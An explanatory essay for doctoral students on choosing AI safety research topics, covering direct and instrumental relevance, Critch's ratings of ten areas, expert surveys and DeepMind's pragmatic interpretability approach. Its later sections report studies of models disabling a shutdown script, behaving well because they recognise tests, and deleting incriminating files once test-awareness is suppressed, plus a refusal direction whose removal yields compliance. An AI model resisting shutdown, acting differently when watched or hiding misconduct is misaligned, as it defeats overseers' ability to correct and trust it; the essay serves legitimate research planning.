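# Choosing research problems for impact in AI safety: direct and instrumental relevance

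## Direct and instrumental ways in which research can help

A doctoral student in computer science who worries about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has to choose a thesis topic. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that the degree takes four to six years, and she will spend most of that time on the topic. She could study interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), robustness (keeping a system reliable when its surroundings change), the mathematical theory of what an agent is, or ways of testing a model for dangerous abilities. She can change topics later, but doing so can be unpleasant. *Swimming Upstream*, a first-hand account of altering a PhD programme to work more directly on AI safety, describes significant institutional pressure against the move.

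Her topic can do good in two ways. The thesis may contain a result that makes AI systems safer. Even if the result matters little, the work may make her a better researcher, get others to listen to her, or produce a tool that other people use. Before she can compare topics in either way, she needs to know what "safer" includes.

### Safety, alignment and existential safety

Andrew Critch, then at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, distinguished three terms in a 2020 post that rated areas of AI research. He uses *AI safety* in its everyday sense of getting AI systems to avoid risks, from those of self-driving cars to those of superintelligent machines. *AI alignment* means getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. Under intent alignment the system tries to do this, and under impact alignment, the stronger form, it succeeds. *AI existential safety* means preventing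 AI technology from posing risks that are morally as bad as human extinction or worse.

Progress on one of the three need not bring progress on the others. Making a car brake for pedestrians in fog improves safety but may have no bearing on extinction. A model that faithfully helps a terrorist is aligned with its user but is not safe. Critch's larger worry is that alignment research mostly studies one person and one AI system, whereas the world will contain many of both. David Krueger makes a similar point in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He argues that systems that obey their developers could lead to an extreme concentration of power, and that systems that obey their users could lead to something a little like anarchy. He adds that partial alignment is also dangerous, because it makes a system useful enough to deploy before anyone has grounds to trust it.

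Other writers define these terms differently. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors, Casper and Mindermann (2026) define alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. They cover only general-purpose systems, which excludes Critch's self-driving cars, and they warn that authors in the field define terms differently. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. They propose that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on bias and privacy, which they say safety researchers often treat as marginal because those researchers are thinking of catastrophes from future systems.

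The choice of definition has practical effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's borders affect who collaborates with whom, which trends people take seriously and whom politicians consult as experts. A student writing on bias in hiring software is clearly working in AI safety by their definition. By Critch's definitions, she may be doing nothing for existential safety, though he rates fairness research as fairly helpful to it for a regulatory reason discussed below. Much of the advice on choosing a topic, including Critch's and 80,000 Hours', takes existential safety as the aim.

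### Direct relevance, instrumental relevance

A topic has *direct relevance* if its results would themselves reduce risk from AI. Suppose a student invents a way of inspecting a model that lets its developers discover, before release, that it has goals they never intended. The method itself reduces the risk, although somebody still has to use it. A topic has *instrumental relevance* if working on it makes later risk-reducing work more likely or better, through skills, reputation, tools, evidence or people.

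Critch and Krueger (2020) draw a similar distinction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of 29 research directions. For each direction they give a "scenario-driven" motivation, meaning the final causal path by which it could reduce existential risk, and for some they also give an "instrumental" one, meaning its benefit to the other directions on their list. One of the 29 is calibrated confidence, which means building systems that are right about 90% of the time when they report 90% confidence. The scenario-driven case is that a developer could use a well-calibrated system to estimate how likely a new AI is to be aligned before deciding to deploy it. The instrumental case is that a learning system that can identify where it is uncertain can direct limited human feedback to the questions where it matters most, and its uncertainty estimates only have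 to be better than chance for this to help. So a modest result in calibration could help a neighbouring field while falling well short of what the deployment decision needs.

Critch and Krueger's "instrumental" covers benefits to other research. The wider sense used here has at least six routes.

- Training the researcher. A student who runs experiments on an unimportant question still learns to compare against a baseline, repeat runs from different random starting points and report confidence intervals, habits that a contributor to *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* finds often missing from safety work by people without such training.
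- Gaining standing. She writes a good paper on a problem her colleagues care about, and they are readier to listen when she later raises one that they have overlooked.
- Building tools and datasets. She assembles a benchmark (a standard test) of whether models behave safely across many languages, a gap Casper and Mindermann identify, and other teams use it to check their own methods.
- Producing evidence for decision-makers. She measures how often models notice that they are undergoing a test, and her figures reach officials through a synthesis such as the one by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed.
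- Showing that a future rule could be met. She builds a prototype of hardware that lets a company prove it is keeping a commitment without exposing its trade secrets, so that nobody can dismiss a treaty or law requiring such proof as technically hopeless.
- Bringing in other people. Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for an academic audience, much of which, in Hendrycks's later account, would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

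Critch considers the fifth route the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety. He starts from what he calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures for technology to bring about or avoid some effect on society, such as demands that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. Legislators rarely impose a demand that looks impossible to satisfy. If the necessary technique is ten years of research away, companies can claim, sincerely or not, that nobody could comply. That claim is harder to sustain if the technique is one year away, and harder still if it already exists. A researcher who publishes a partial solution early therefore makes a rule more likely, even if the eventual rule relies on a different method. This is why Critch values work on fairness, where the demand already exists and meeting it makes AI governance as a whole more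 credible. His condition is that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since the mechanism depends on people believing true reports of what is feasible.

The line between direct and instrumental relevance is not sharp. Other researchers can build on a test for dangerous capabilities, and regulators can use its results as evidence. If a company cancels a release because of the results, one could reasonably call the test's relevance direct. Casper and Mindermann note that such assessments already determine whether developers can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars. Choosing the right label matters less than being able to say who has to act next and what they have to do.

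### Tracing the path from research to risk

A *theory of change* sets out the steps from a piece of research to a reduction in risk, including who has to do what. For the inspection method imagined above, there might be four steps: the student gets the method to work on a small model, it then works on the far larger models that companies sell, a company runs it before release, and the company acts on a bad result. If each step has a 70% chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is invented, but the exercise shows where a plan is weak. Here, two of the four steps depend on a company's behaviour rather than on anything in the thesis. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a guide by a doctoral student, recommends including a theory of change in a personal research agenda, along with an account of how the agenda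 fits with other people's work and how each project fits the agenda.

A student who chooses a project for its instrumental value has to explain how it would lead to reduced risk, just as she would for a project with direct value. It isn't enough to say that she will learn a lot. She also has to say what she will be able to do afterwards, and why she would then use that ability on something that reduces risk.

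A chain can hold at every step and still describe something that was going to happen anyway. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or project. If a company's own engineers would have found the same method eighteen months later, the student's contribution is eighteen months of earlier use, which could be worth a great deal or almost nothing depending on what happens in those months. Critch makes an argument of this kind about robustness. Firms cannot sell products that break whenever conditions change, so they have every incentive to fund the work themselves. What other researchers are doing also changes the sum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts the growth in applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, at roughly twentyfold over three years. With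 that many people looking for projects, an obvious and fashionable problem is less likely to go begging. (Several people may each be necessary to one result, and then there are rival ways to divide the credit.)

*Comparative advantage* is the work a person does best relative to what others could do in their place. The student might be twice as good at large experiments as whoever would otherwise take her position, and ten times as good at proving theorems. She would be the better candidate for both jobs, but if theorems and experiments are about equally valuable to the field, it would gain more from her theorems, even if she were the best experimentalist in her group. The doctoral guide asks readers what "unfair advantage" they have over everyone else. 80,000 Hours likewise expects how much good someone does in any of the field's roles to depend mainly on personal fit.

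### When the routes point different ways

A topic doesn't have to help in every way to be worth studying. Critch rates agent foundations, the study of basic definitions and theorems about agents and their decisions, as only somewhat helpful, because a deep understanding of decision-making could also serve advertisers who want to manipulate the public, or the builders of a dangerous system. Yet of the ten areas he considers, he gives it the highest *educational value*, his term for what studying an area teaches a person about existential safety, apart from the use of its results. He thinks it does the best job of questioning potentially faulty assumptions. For example, if people carry out an AI-related operation a million times and want to be just 55% sure that it never causes a catastrophe, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each instance. A student who understands this will think differently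 about a safety method that works 99% of the time, whatever field she ends up in.

The same result can help later research and make the world more dangerous. Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Progress on getting one AI system to serve one person helps the researchers who will later study many systems serving many people, but it may also lead companies to release many such systems at once, before anyone understands how they interact.

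Saying that a project "might help safety" can obscure which kind of help is meant. A student who wants to make image classifiers robust to unusual inputs may mean that her technique will carry over to much more powerful systems, in which case she has to consider Critch and Krueger's warning that techniques which fail to carry over can create a false sense of security. She may mean that the project will teach her to think about systems in changing conditions, in which case she has to compare it with other ways of learning the same thing. Or she may mean that a paper at a leading conference will help her get a job. Each of these claims could be true and could be checked, but the vague version is hard to check because a speaker challenged on one meaning can switch to another without noticing. The doctoral guide advises people who are not yet ready to contribute to the field to choose projects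 for what they would personally learn, rather than rationalising them because "they might help with safety".

It is also a mistake to dismiss a topic because it isn't labelled as safety research. 80,000 Hours observes that much relevant academic work isn't presented as being about existential risk, and lists interpretability and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) among the topics that could be highly relevant. A commenter on *Critch on career advice for junior AI x-risk concerned* raises a less clear case, machine learning that needs less data. This research makes AI more capable, but it could also help systems learn human values from fewer examples, which matters because developers in a race might be tempted to provide too few. The commenter saw arguments on both sides and did not settle the question.

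People who accept all of these terms still choose differently. Some rate each research area on several criteria, as Critch does. Some start with a goal for advanced AI and work back to a project that can be tested on today's models, while others start with the deepest open questions, even where no test exists yet. Others think their first duty is to avoid work that speeds up AI or its release. Some advisers tell newcomers to build skill and standing first, which leads to the argument over doctorates. Much of the disagreement is factual, about how many years remain before AI systems can do most of the research themselves and how well anyone can predict which research will prove valuable. The rest is partly about how much credit one contributor may claim for a shared achievement and by whose standard to measure that achievement.

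## Scoring research areas on several counts

A student who asks which topic would do most for AI safety often gets a one-word answer, such as "interpretability". She can't tell from this whether her adviser thinks the results matter, thinks the training is good, or is going by how neglected the area used to be. With a separate score for each of these, she could see the reasons and weigh them to suit her own position. A first-year doctoral student may care a lot about what an area would teach her, while a foundation that wants results within two years will care much less about that.

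Separate scores also help people find out what they disagree about. Two advisers may agree that an area is important, but one may think it already has enough researchers. They can check how many people work in it, whereas if they compare only overall verdicts, they may end up arguing about its importance, on which they already agree. A student often has to choose a whole area anyway, because when she applies to a supervisor she knows roughly which field she will work in but not what her third paper will be about.

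### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known scheme of this kind comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It estimates the good that one more researcher would do by multiplying three ratios:

good done / extra researcher = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in researchers) × (% increase in researchers / extra researcher)

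*Importance* is the good done per percent of the problem solved, *tractability* is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in researchers, and *neglectedness* is the percent increase in researchers per extra researcher. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra researcher, because the other terms cancel.

Suppose one field has 20 researchers and another has 500. A newcomer increases the number of researchers by 5% in the small field or 0.2% in the large one. Suppose also that in both fields, solving 1% of the problem does one unit of good, and a 1% increase in researchers solves 0.1% of the problem. The newcomer would then do 1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units of good in the small field and 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 units in the large one. The large field would have to be 25 times as important, or 25 times as tractable, for her to do as much good there.

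The formula is true by definition, but the example assumes that both fields have the same tractability. That means a 1% increase in researchers produces the same progress whatever the size of the field, so growing from 20 people to 40 achieves as much as growing from 500 to 1,000. Progress then rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, and the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there. (If progress is k × ln R, where R is the number of researchers, the next one adds about k/R.) Such steeply diminishing returns are plausible where early arrivals take the easy problems. If each researcher instead made the same amount of progress regardless of the field's size, a 1% increase would achieve 25 times as much in the large field, because it would add five people rather than a fifth of a person, and the small field would lose its advantage. Very small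 fields may even have increasing returns, if a lone theorist gets little done until somebody else can check her proofs.

The student also has to define the field the same way for all three ratios. It would be cheating to multiply the importance of making AI systems reliable in general by the neglectedness of her supervisor's particular approach.

### Critch's ten areas

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) uses a different set of scales, each out of 10. It has no score for tractability and adds one for educational value. The *helpfulness* score reflects how people are likely to use an area's results, including harmfully, and doesn't assume that all of them care about safety. The *neglect* score compares an area's technical progress with how much Critch thinks it needs, rather than counting its researchers. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and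 forecast it for 2030, which is useful to someone whose thesis will take years. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and assigned them with essentially no deference to other researchers' judgement.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness (systems that cope when conditions change) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
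| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several AI systems that interact) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
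| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability (making people and institutions answerable for their systems) | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch did not add the columns up, and the order of the areas depends a good deal on how one combines them. On helpfulness alone, accountability ties with interpretability for first place. If a student adds educational value with equal weight, interpretability and computational social choice lead with 14 points, while accountability gets 11, level with agent foundations and fairness. She therefore has to decide how much her own education matters before she can use the table to rank the areas.

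Critch gives robustness 1 for helpfulness because he expects progress in it mainly to let companies release products sooner, and because he thinks its researchers rarely reflect on the society that will receive those products. He still gives it 4 for educational value. Robustness researchers can practise asking how a system that was safe the first 1,000 times could stay safe the next million as its surroundings change, a question that matters for existential safety.

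Agent foundations has nearly the opposite problem. Critch thought around half of the world's progress in it came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and expected little growth in universities. He gave it a 3 for helpfulness by averaging over the misuses already mentioned and work on real ethical problems, which he thinks could be extremely helpful. This surprised Raemon, who reviewed the post, because a mildly useful area could get the same 3 as one that mixes very useful and harmful work. The average is a poor estimate of how helpful a student's work would be if she can choose where to apply her theorems. Critch suggests applying them to interpretability, fairness, social choice or accountability.

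Critch gives interpretability an 8, partly because developers who can see inside their systems will misjudge them less often. He thinks it may matter more that rival companies and countries could inspect one another's systems and so reach agreements more easily. He cites game theory work in which players who can partly see each other's reasoning cooperate more readily. He gives interpretability a 6 for educational value because of some surprising results in which researchers kept a system understandable without losing much performance, which changes how much openness society can reasonably ask for.

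Accountability also scores 8, based on an analogy with medicine. Most companies need certification to develop synthetic viruses, and those allowed to do so must follow standard safety procedures and admit outside auditors. Critch observed that in 2020 no comparable public rules governed what a technology company developed in its own laboratory. He hoped that researchers who had become uneasy about unaccountable algorithms would become uneasy about unaccountable companies too. The educational score is only 3 because so little technical work existed to learn from, though he hoped this would not discourage people.

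### Showing that a rule is feasible

The high scores rest on the earlier argument about governance demands, that research makes a rule more likely by showing that it is feasible. Critch distinguishes these demands from consumer demand, which companies earn money by satisfying. When a company meets a governance demand, it also gives evidence that the demand can be met, which undermines any rival that has been claiming otherwise. He advises anticipating the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and starting now on the techniques to meet them.

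Critch thinks research on fairness and interpretability meets existing demands, and that computational social choice will meet a future one. He expects that once companies can build powerful AI that does what an individual user wants, economic and political pressure will push them to sell it widely. He expects society to then become much harder to understand and events to move too fast for people to supervise, so algorithms will have to hold other algorithms accountable. That requires methods for combining many people's wishes into one decision. Critch opposes leaving future AI systems to invent these methods, because people who hadn't worked on the subject couldn't tell whether the answers were reasonable.

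Koen Holtman, who used to work for a company that made medical equipment, accepted the principle in a comment on Critch's post but drew different conclusions from it. Makers of medical devices that contain AI must document every step of development, and a regulator can inspect the records and keep the product off the market. Governments could demand the same of companies developing other powerful AI without waiting for advances in interpretability, fairness or accountability research. Holtman therefore rated those three areas lower, and rated problems for which he saw no low-tech substitute higher, such as making systems accept correction.

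Casper and Mindermann offer some recent support for Holtman. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives for companies to use them. They also call for work that fits Critch's account well, such as the hardware for proving compliance mentioned earlier. Critch's argument therefore seems strongest where the lack of a technique is holding up a rule, and a student who relies on it should be able to name the rule. One commenter asked Critch for more detailed examples of this kind.

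Daniel Filan had a different worry, that governments make bad demands as well as good ones. For example, an established company may capture its regulator and get rules that keep out competitors. Critch replied that he values Europe's data-protection law, even if the first version isn't right, because it began a process that gives governments a say over what companies' systems may do with information about people. He agreed with Filan that researchers should help meet only legitimate demands.

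### Christiano's objections

The two 1s are the most disputed scores in the table. Paul Christiano questioned the reasoning behind both. He was first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that Critch lists among the area's best.

Christiano thought Critch's view of robustness assumed that companies release a product when its reliability reaches a fixed level. If so, faster progress on reliability only brings the release date forward. Christiano suggested that companies weigh several qualities, and might release when, say, reliability and speed add up to enough. For example, suppose reliability and speed each improve by one point a year from zero, and the company releases at a total of ten. The product comes out after five years with five points of each. If research doubles the rate of progress on reliability, the product comes out after three years and four months and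 is safer, with 6.7 points of reliability and 3.3 of speed. If the company instead looked only at reliability and required five points, the same research would bring the release forward to two and a half years without making the product more reliable.

Critch confirmed that he more or less held the fixed-level view. He thinks reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that it can roughly be treated as the only factor. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Casper and Mindermann describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), which fits Critch's view. But they also report that developers are releasing models that outperform PhD-level experts on some biology and chemistry benchmarks, with safeguards that users can consistently get around. Critch's rule may hold only for the reliability that customers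 pay for, and not for the kind that protects everybody else. If so, research on the second kind could make released systems safer and would deserve a score above 1.

Critch's score of 1 for preference learning reflects his broader claim that progress in AI alignment generally doesn't help existential safety, because it speeds up the release of powerful systems and leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. He saw two ways alignment might help. It could serve as a metaphor for steering AI's effects on the whole world, which he thinks neglects the interactions among many people and systems. Or someone could use it to build AI for making the world safer, which he considers close to taking over the world. Christiano replied that Critch had left out the ordinary argument that AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, which would be very bad if they were much more competent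 than people. Developers who can control what their systems are trying to do are less likely to cause this. Another commenter, Nisan, used Critch's own mechanism to argue that alignment does help, since better techniques would make it easier to demand that companies not sell products that do what nobody wants.

Christiano then asked what technical research remained to be done once single systems obeyed single users. Firms, governments, markets and democracies could use such systems too. If those institutions needed improving, he would rather people improved them directly, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Critch answered that amplifying everyone's power to get what they want does not make a society more likely to survive. He added that a system also has to fit into society, so it must be transparent and visibly fair, or people will fight over what it is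 doing. He thought existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than a system being misaligned with its users or creators.

Nisan's point and the ordinary argument for alignment hold even if most of the danger comes from interactions among many systems, because an uncontrolled system would make those interactions worse. A score of 1 gives little weight to either argument.

Vanessa Kosoy separated aligning one system with one user from aligning all AI systems with society. She said that which deserves more work depends on how fast each would progress anyway, how hard each is, whether the second has to wait for the first, and how bad a future ruled by a small elite would be for everyone else. She was not convinced that Critch had shown the second should come first. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for an alignment newsletter, estimated a 10% risk of existential failure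 from systems not trying to do what people want if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. He thought he might agree with Critch about companies' incentives and differ mainly in being more optimistic about ordinary governance. A helpfulness score therefore depends on the scorer's overall view of how AI could go wrong, so a student who doesn't share that view can't simply adopt the score.

### Lists that many people made

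Asking more people might reduce the influence of any one view. Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus* came out of a two-day meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The writers updated the previous year's edition, which drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of priorities. They sent the draft to a steering committee of 14 and all the participants, and revised it over several rounds to bring out points of broad agreement. Contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers.

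The result selects priorities without ranking them. Casper and Mindermann single out three as critical after the past year's developments: preventing and withstanding misuse, making models safe when anyone can download them, and finding tests and controls that work on systems able to undermine oversight. They also list priorities under seven policy headings, from cyber attacks to mental health, with no scores. Occasionally they make a judgement that would help someone choose a problem. For instance, they consider the science of child safety comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting people to adopt common standards, so a student might infer that another detection method would add little. But when priorities are set by seeking broad agreement, there is no obvious way to tell contributors that their field matters less than someone else's.

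In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas and tried to rank them. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written key papers in each sub-area, to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, about 10%. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The first, measuring importance, was that solving the sub-area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, measuring tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They call the product of the two average ratings, at most 25, the sub-area's "promise".

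| Sub-area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
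| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Very few people rated each sub-area. Only three rated the importance of the top one, and if one of them had chosen 4 instead of 5, it would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, and note that they cannot check whether respondents favoured their own fields. The broader pattern is probably more reliable than the exact order. Six of the top ten sub-areas concern better tests for dangerous abilities, and traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom.

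O'Brien and colleagues multiply two scores, but their product differs from the formula above. Agreement on a five-point scale doesn't measure how much good a solution would do, so a promise score of 20 doesn't mean an area is twice as good as one that scores 10. They don't score neglectedness separately, though asking about an *extra* $10 million captures some of it. The two-year limit also puts slow work at a disadvantage. Respondents gave access control and interface hardening 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. They gave methods for getting a model to reveal what it knows 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. A funder with $10 million might reasonably choose other areas. The low tractability scores are weaker evidence against these areas for a doctoral student, who has four to six years and a much smaller budget.

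### How the neglect forecasts are doing

About four years before 2030, we can see roughly where Critch's forecasts are heading. Counts of people are only indirect evidence, because he scored progress relative to need. For example, he scored human-robot interaction 4 for neglect in 2020, even though it was an established field, because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it. He said he would have given it 3 based on the field's size. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues gives a crude count by area: 16 people rated the detection of hidden abilities in models, seven or eight rated the validation of interpretability methods, and 29 of the 105 sub-areas had too few ratings to rank. They spread their invitations about evenly across categories, but people's willingness to answer a survey is a poor guide to how many work in a field.

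The state of the problems is more informative. Critch expected the neglect score for robustness to fall to 1 because companies need reliable products. They do, but unreliability is still holding back AI agents, so that incentive has not been enough so far. He expected the score for interpretability to fall from 6 to 2. In the survey, understanding how language models reason scored 5 out of 5 for importance and 3.5 for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues think it probably needs a larger programme lasting several years. Researchers don't seem close to meeting that need, though only three or four people rated this area.

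Critch's forecast of 0 for multi-agent reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Every sub-area of multi-agent interactions ranked in the survey's top 30, and Casper and Mindermann say that how to manage risks from multi-agent systems is still being researched. But Critch was forecasting progress in training such systems, and he doubted that the field would become more civic-minded. These findings roughly match his fear that researchers would do plenty of work on making AI systems interact and too little on making the interactions safe.

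The table's omissions are a larger problem for a student. Critch scored only areas where groups were already publishing, and the table has no row for tests for dangerous abilities, which dominate the 2025 survey. A student who began a doctorate in 2020 in the top-scoring area would have finished at about the time experts were ranking a different kind of work highest. Whether anyone could have foreseen this depends on how well experts can predict such changes. None of these scales measures how much an area speeds up AI in general, which Hendrycks treats as a separate criterion. A good score for an area also doesn't identify a good project within it. Interpretability's score of 8 covers both a method that lets rival countries verify a treaty and a tool that helps one company debug its product faster.

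## Working backwards from a safety goal

A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda has a method for choosing a project within a research area. The researcher starts from what would have to happen for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can) to go well, then works back to something she can test on an existing model.

The team adopted the method after giving up a more ambitious aim. It works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from the numbers inside it, and it used to hope for a nearly complete explanation. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, wrote that Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues explained the change in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Progress towards full explanations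 had disappointed them. Models had also begun to do things that safety researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they were being tested, so researchers could answer more of the important questions by experiment.

### From a theory of change to a proxy task

The researcher begins with a theory of change and uses it to pick a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would bring us closer to advanced AI going well. The North Star usually concerns future models, so she can't test it directly. She therefore needs a *proxy task*, an objective test she can run on today's models. Success on it should count as progress towards the North Star.

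| Aim | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently in tests | Find a current model that behaves differently because it recognises a test, and suppress the difference |
| Catch an AI that schemes against its developers | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a model to have a known goal, and see whether researchers who haven't been told can find it |
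| Catch an AI that schemes against its developers | Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies in natural settings, such as a model's answers about tests it faked |
| Improve fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data | Train on data in which every example contains the cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |

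To judge a proxy task, a researcher should imagine succeeding at it and ask whether she would then believe she was closer to the North Star. If not, she needs a different task. The team applies this test to its own examples. In the best-known hidden-goal experiment, the researchers looking for the goal had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever search. Lie detection first requires natural examples of lying, and the team thinks it would be reasonable to wait until somebody finds better ones.

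A proxy task can also test a prediction. Members of the team once claimed that a single direction in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, which other researchers can check.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team narrows the useful problems that have a proxy task to those where interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage. These researchers know how to manipulate a model's internals and how to investigate odd behaviour without fooling themselves. Once they have chosen a problem on that basis, however, they should try the simplest methods first, even methods that ignore the internals.

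The team did this when it investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. A model was solving maths problems and had been told that it would shut down when it asked for the next one, but it could disable the script that did this. Sometimes it did, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's own model, and guessed that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. So the researchers stopped, having never looked inside the model. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not cover every model.)

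### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from another company. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran the model through 100 invented scenarios that offered a chance to do something wrong and get away with it. In one, a compliance scan was about to uncover the model's misconduct, and a maintenance window let it delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the previous model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in over 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception, could not rule out that recognising tests was partly responsible for the low rates it found, Fortune (2025) reported.

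Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to find out what the model would do if it didn't recognise the test. They wrote one prompt saying that the AI was being tested and another saying that it was talking to a user. They subtracted the model's activations on the second prompt from those on the first to get a *steering vector*, a direction that roughly represents being in a test. They then pushed the model's activations the opposite way throughout each scenario. They tried 14 vectors, four from pairs of prompts and ten from another method described below. All 14 made the model mention testing less often, and some also made it misbehave. The misbehaviour rate reached 8–9% with the most effective vectors and was between 0% and 5% with most of them. Pushing the model in ten random directions produced no misbehaviour, which is evidence that the vectors didn't cause misbehaviour just by damaging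 the model.

The well-known figure of roughly 8% is uncertain. It comes from the most effective of 14 vectors, and with only 100 scenarios, eight failures are compatible with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%. It also depends on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing test recognition raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases, while Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in over 40%. In a third set, about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. The researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get large effects without making the model incoherent. Anthropic wants a more systematic way to do this, and can't fully rule out that some vectors carried information about ethical behaviour as well as tests.

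Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also really improved on its predecessor. The DeepMind team describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic is more cautious, noting that recognising a test might remind a model of its principles. For someone choosing a research problem, the case for the method holds whichever explanation is right, because a crude technique that a researcher could explain in a paragraph showed before release that Anthropic's main alignment tests made the model look better behaved than it was.

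### A year spent on the wrong measurement

The DeepMind team's other main example is its own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. A model represents many concepts in the same set of numbers, so it is hard to tell from any one number what the model is representing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite those numbers as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will correspond to one concept that a person can recognise.

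The team measured how accurately the rewritten version could stand in for the original numbers when it used only a given number of dictionary items, and invented designs that scored better. A perfect score would have been wonderful but looked unrealistic, and no one could say how much error was acceptable or what a somewhat smaller error would let anyone do. Nanda doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. A list of posts by János Kramár, a member of the team, includes one on improving the technique and a later one reporting negative results and a decision to give it lower priority.

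The team learned more when it asked what the technique was good for. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable dictionary items would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. As a partial exception, such classifiers seemed better at spotting personal information, although they did worse on English-only data. Attempts to use sparse autoencoders to remove particular knowledge from a model also went poorly. If a researcher already knew which concept she wanted to detect or change, simpler methods usually worked better. But sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. One project found by accident that a model has internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

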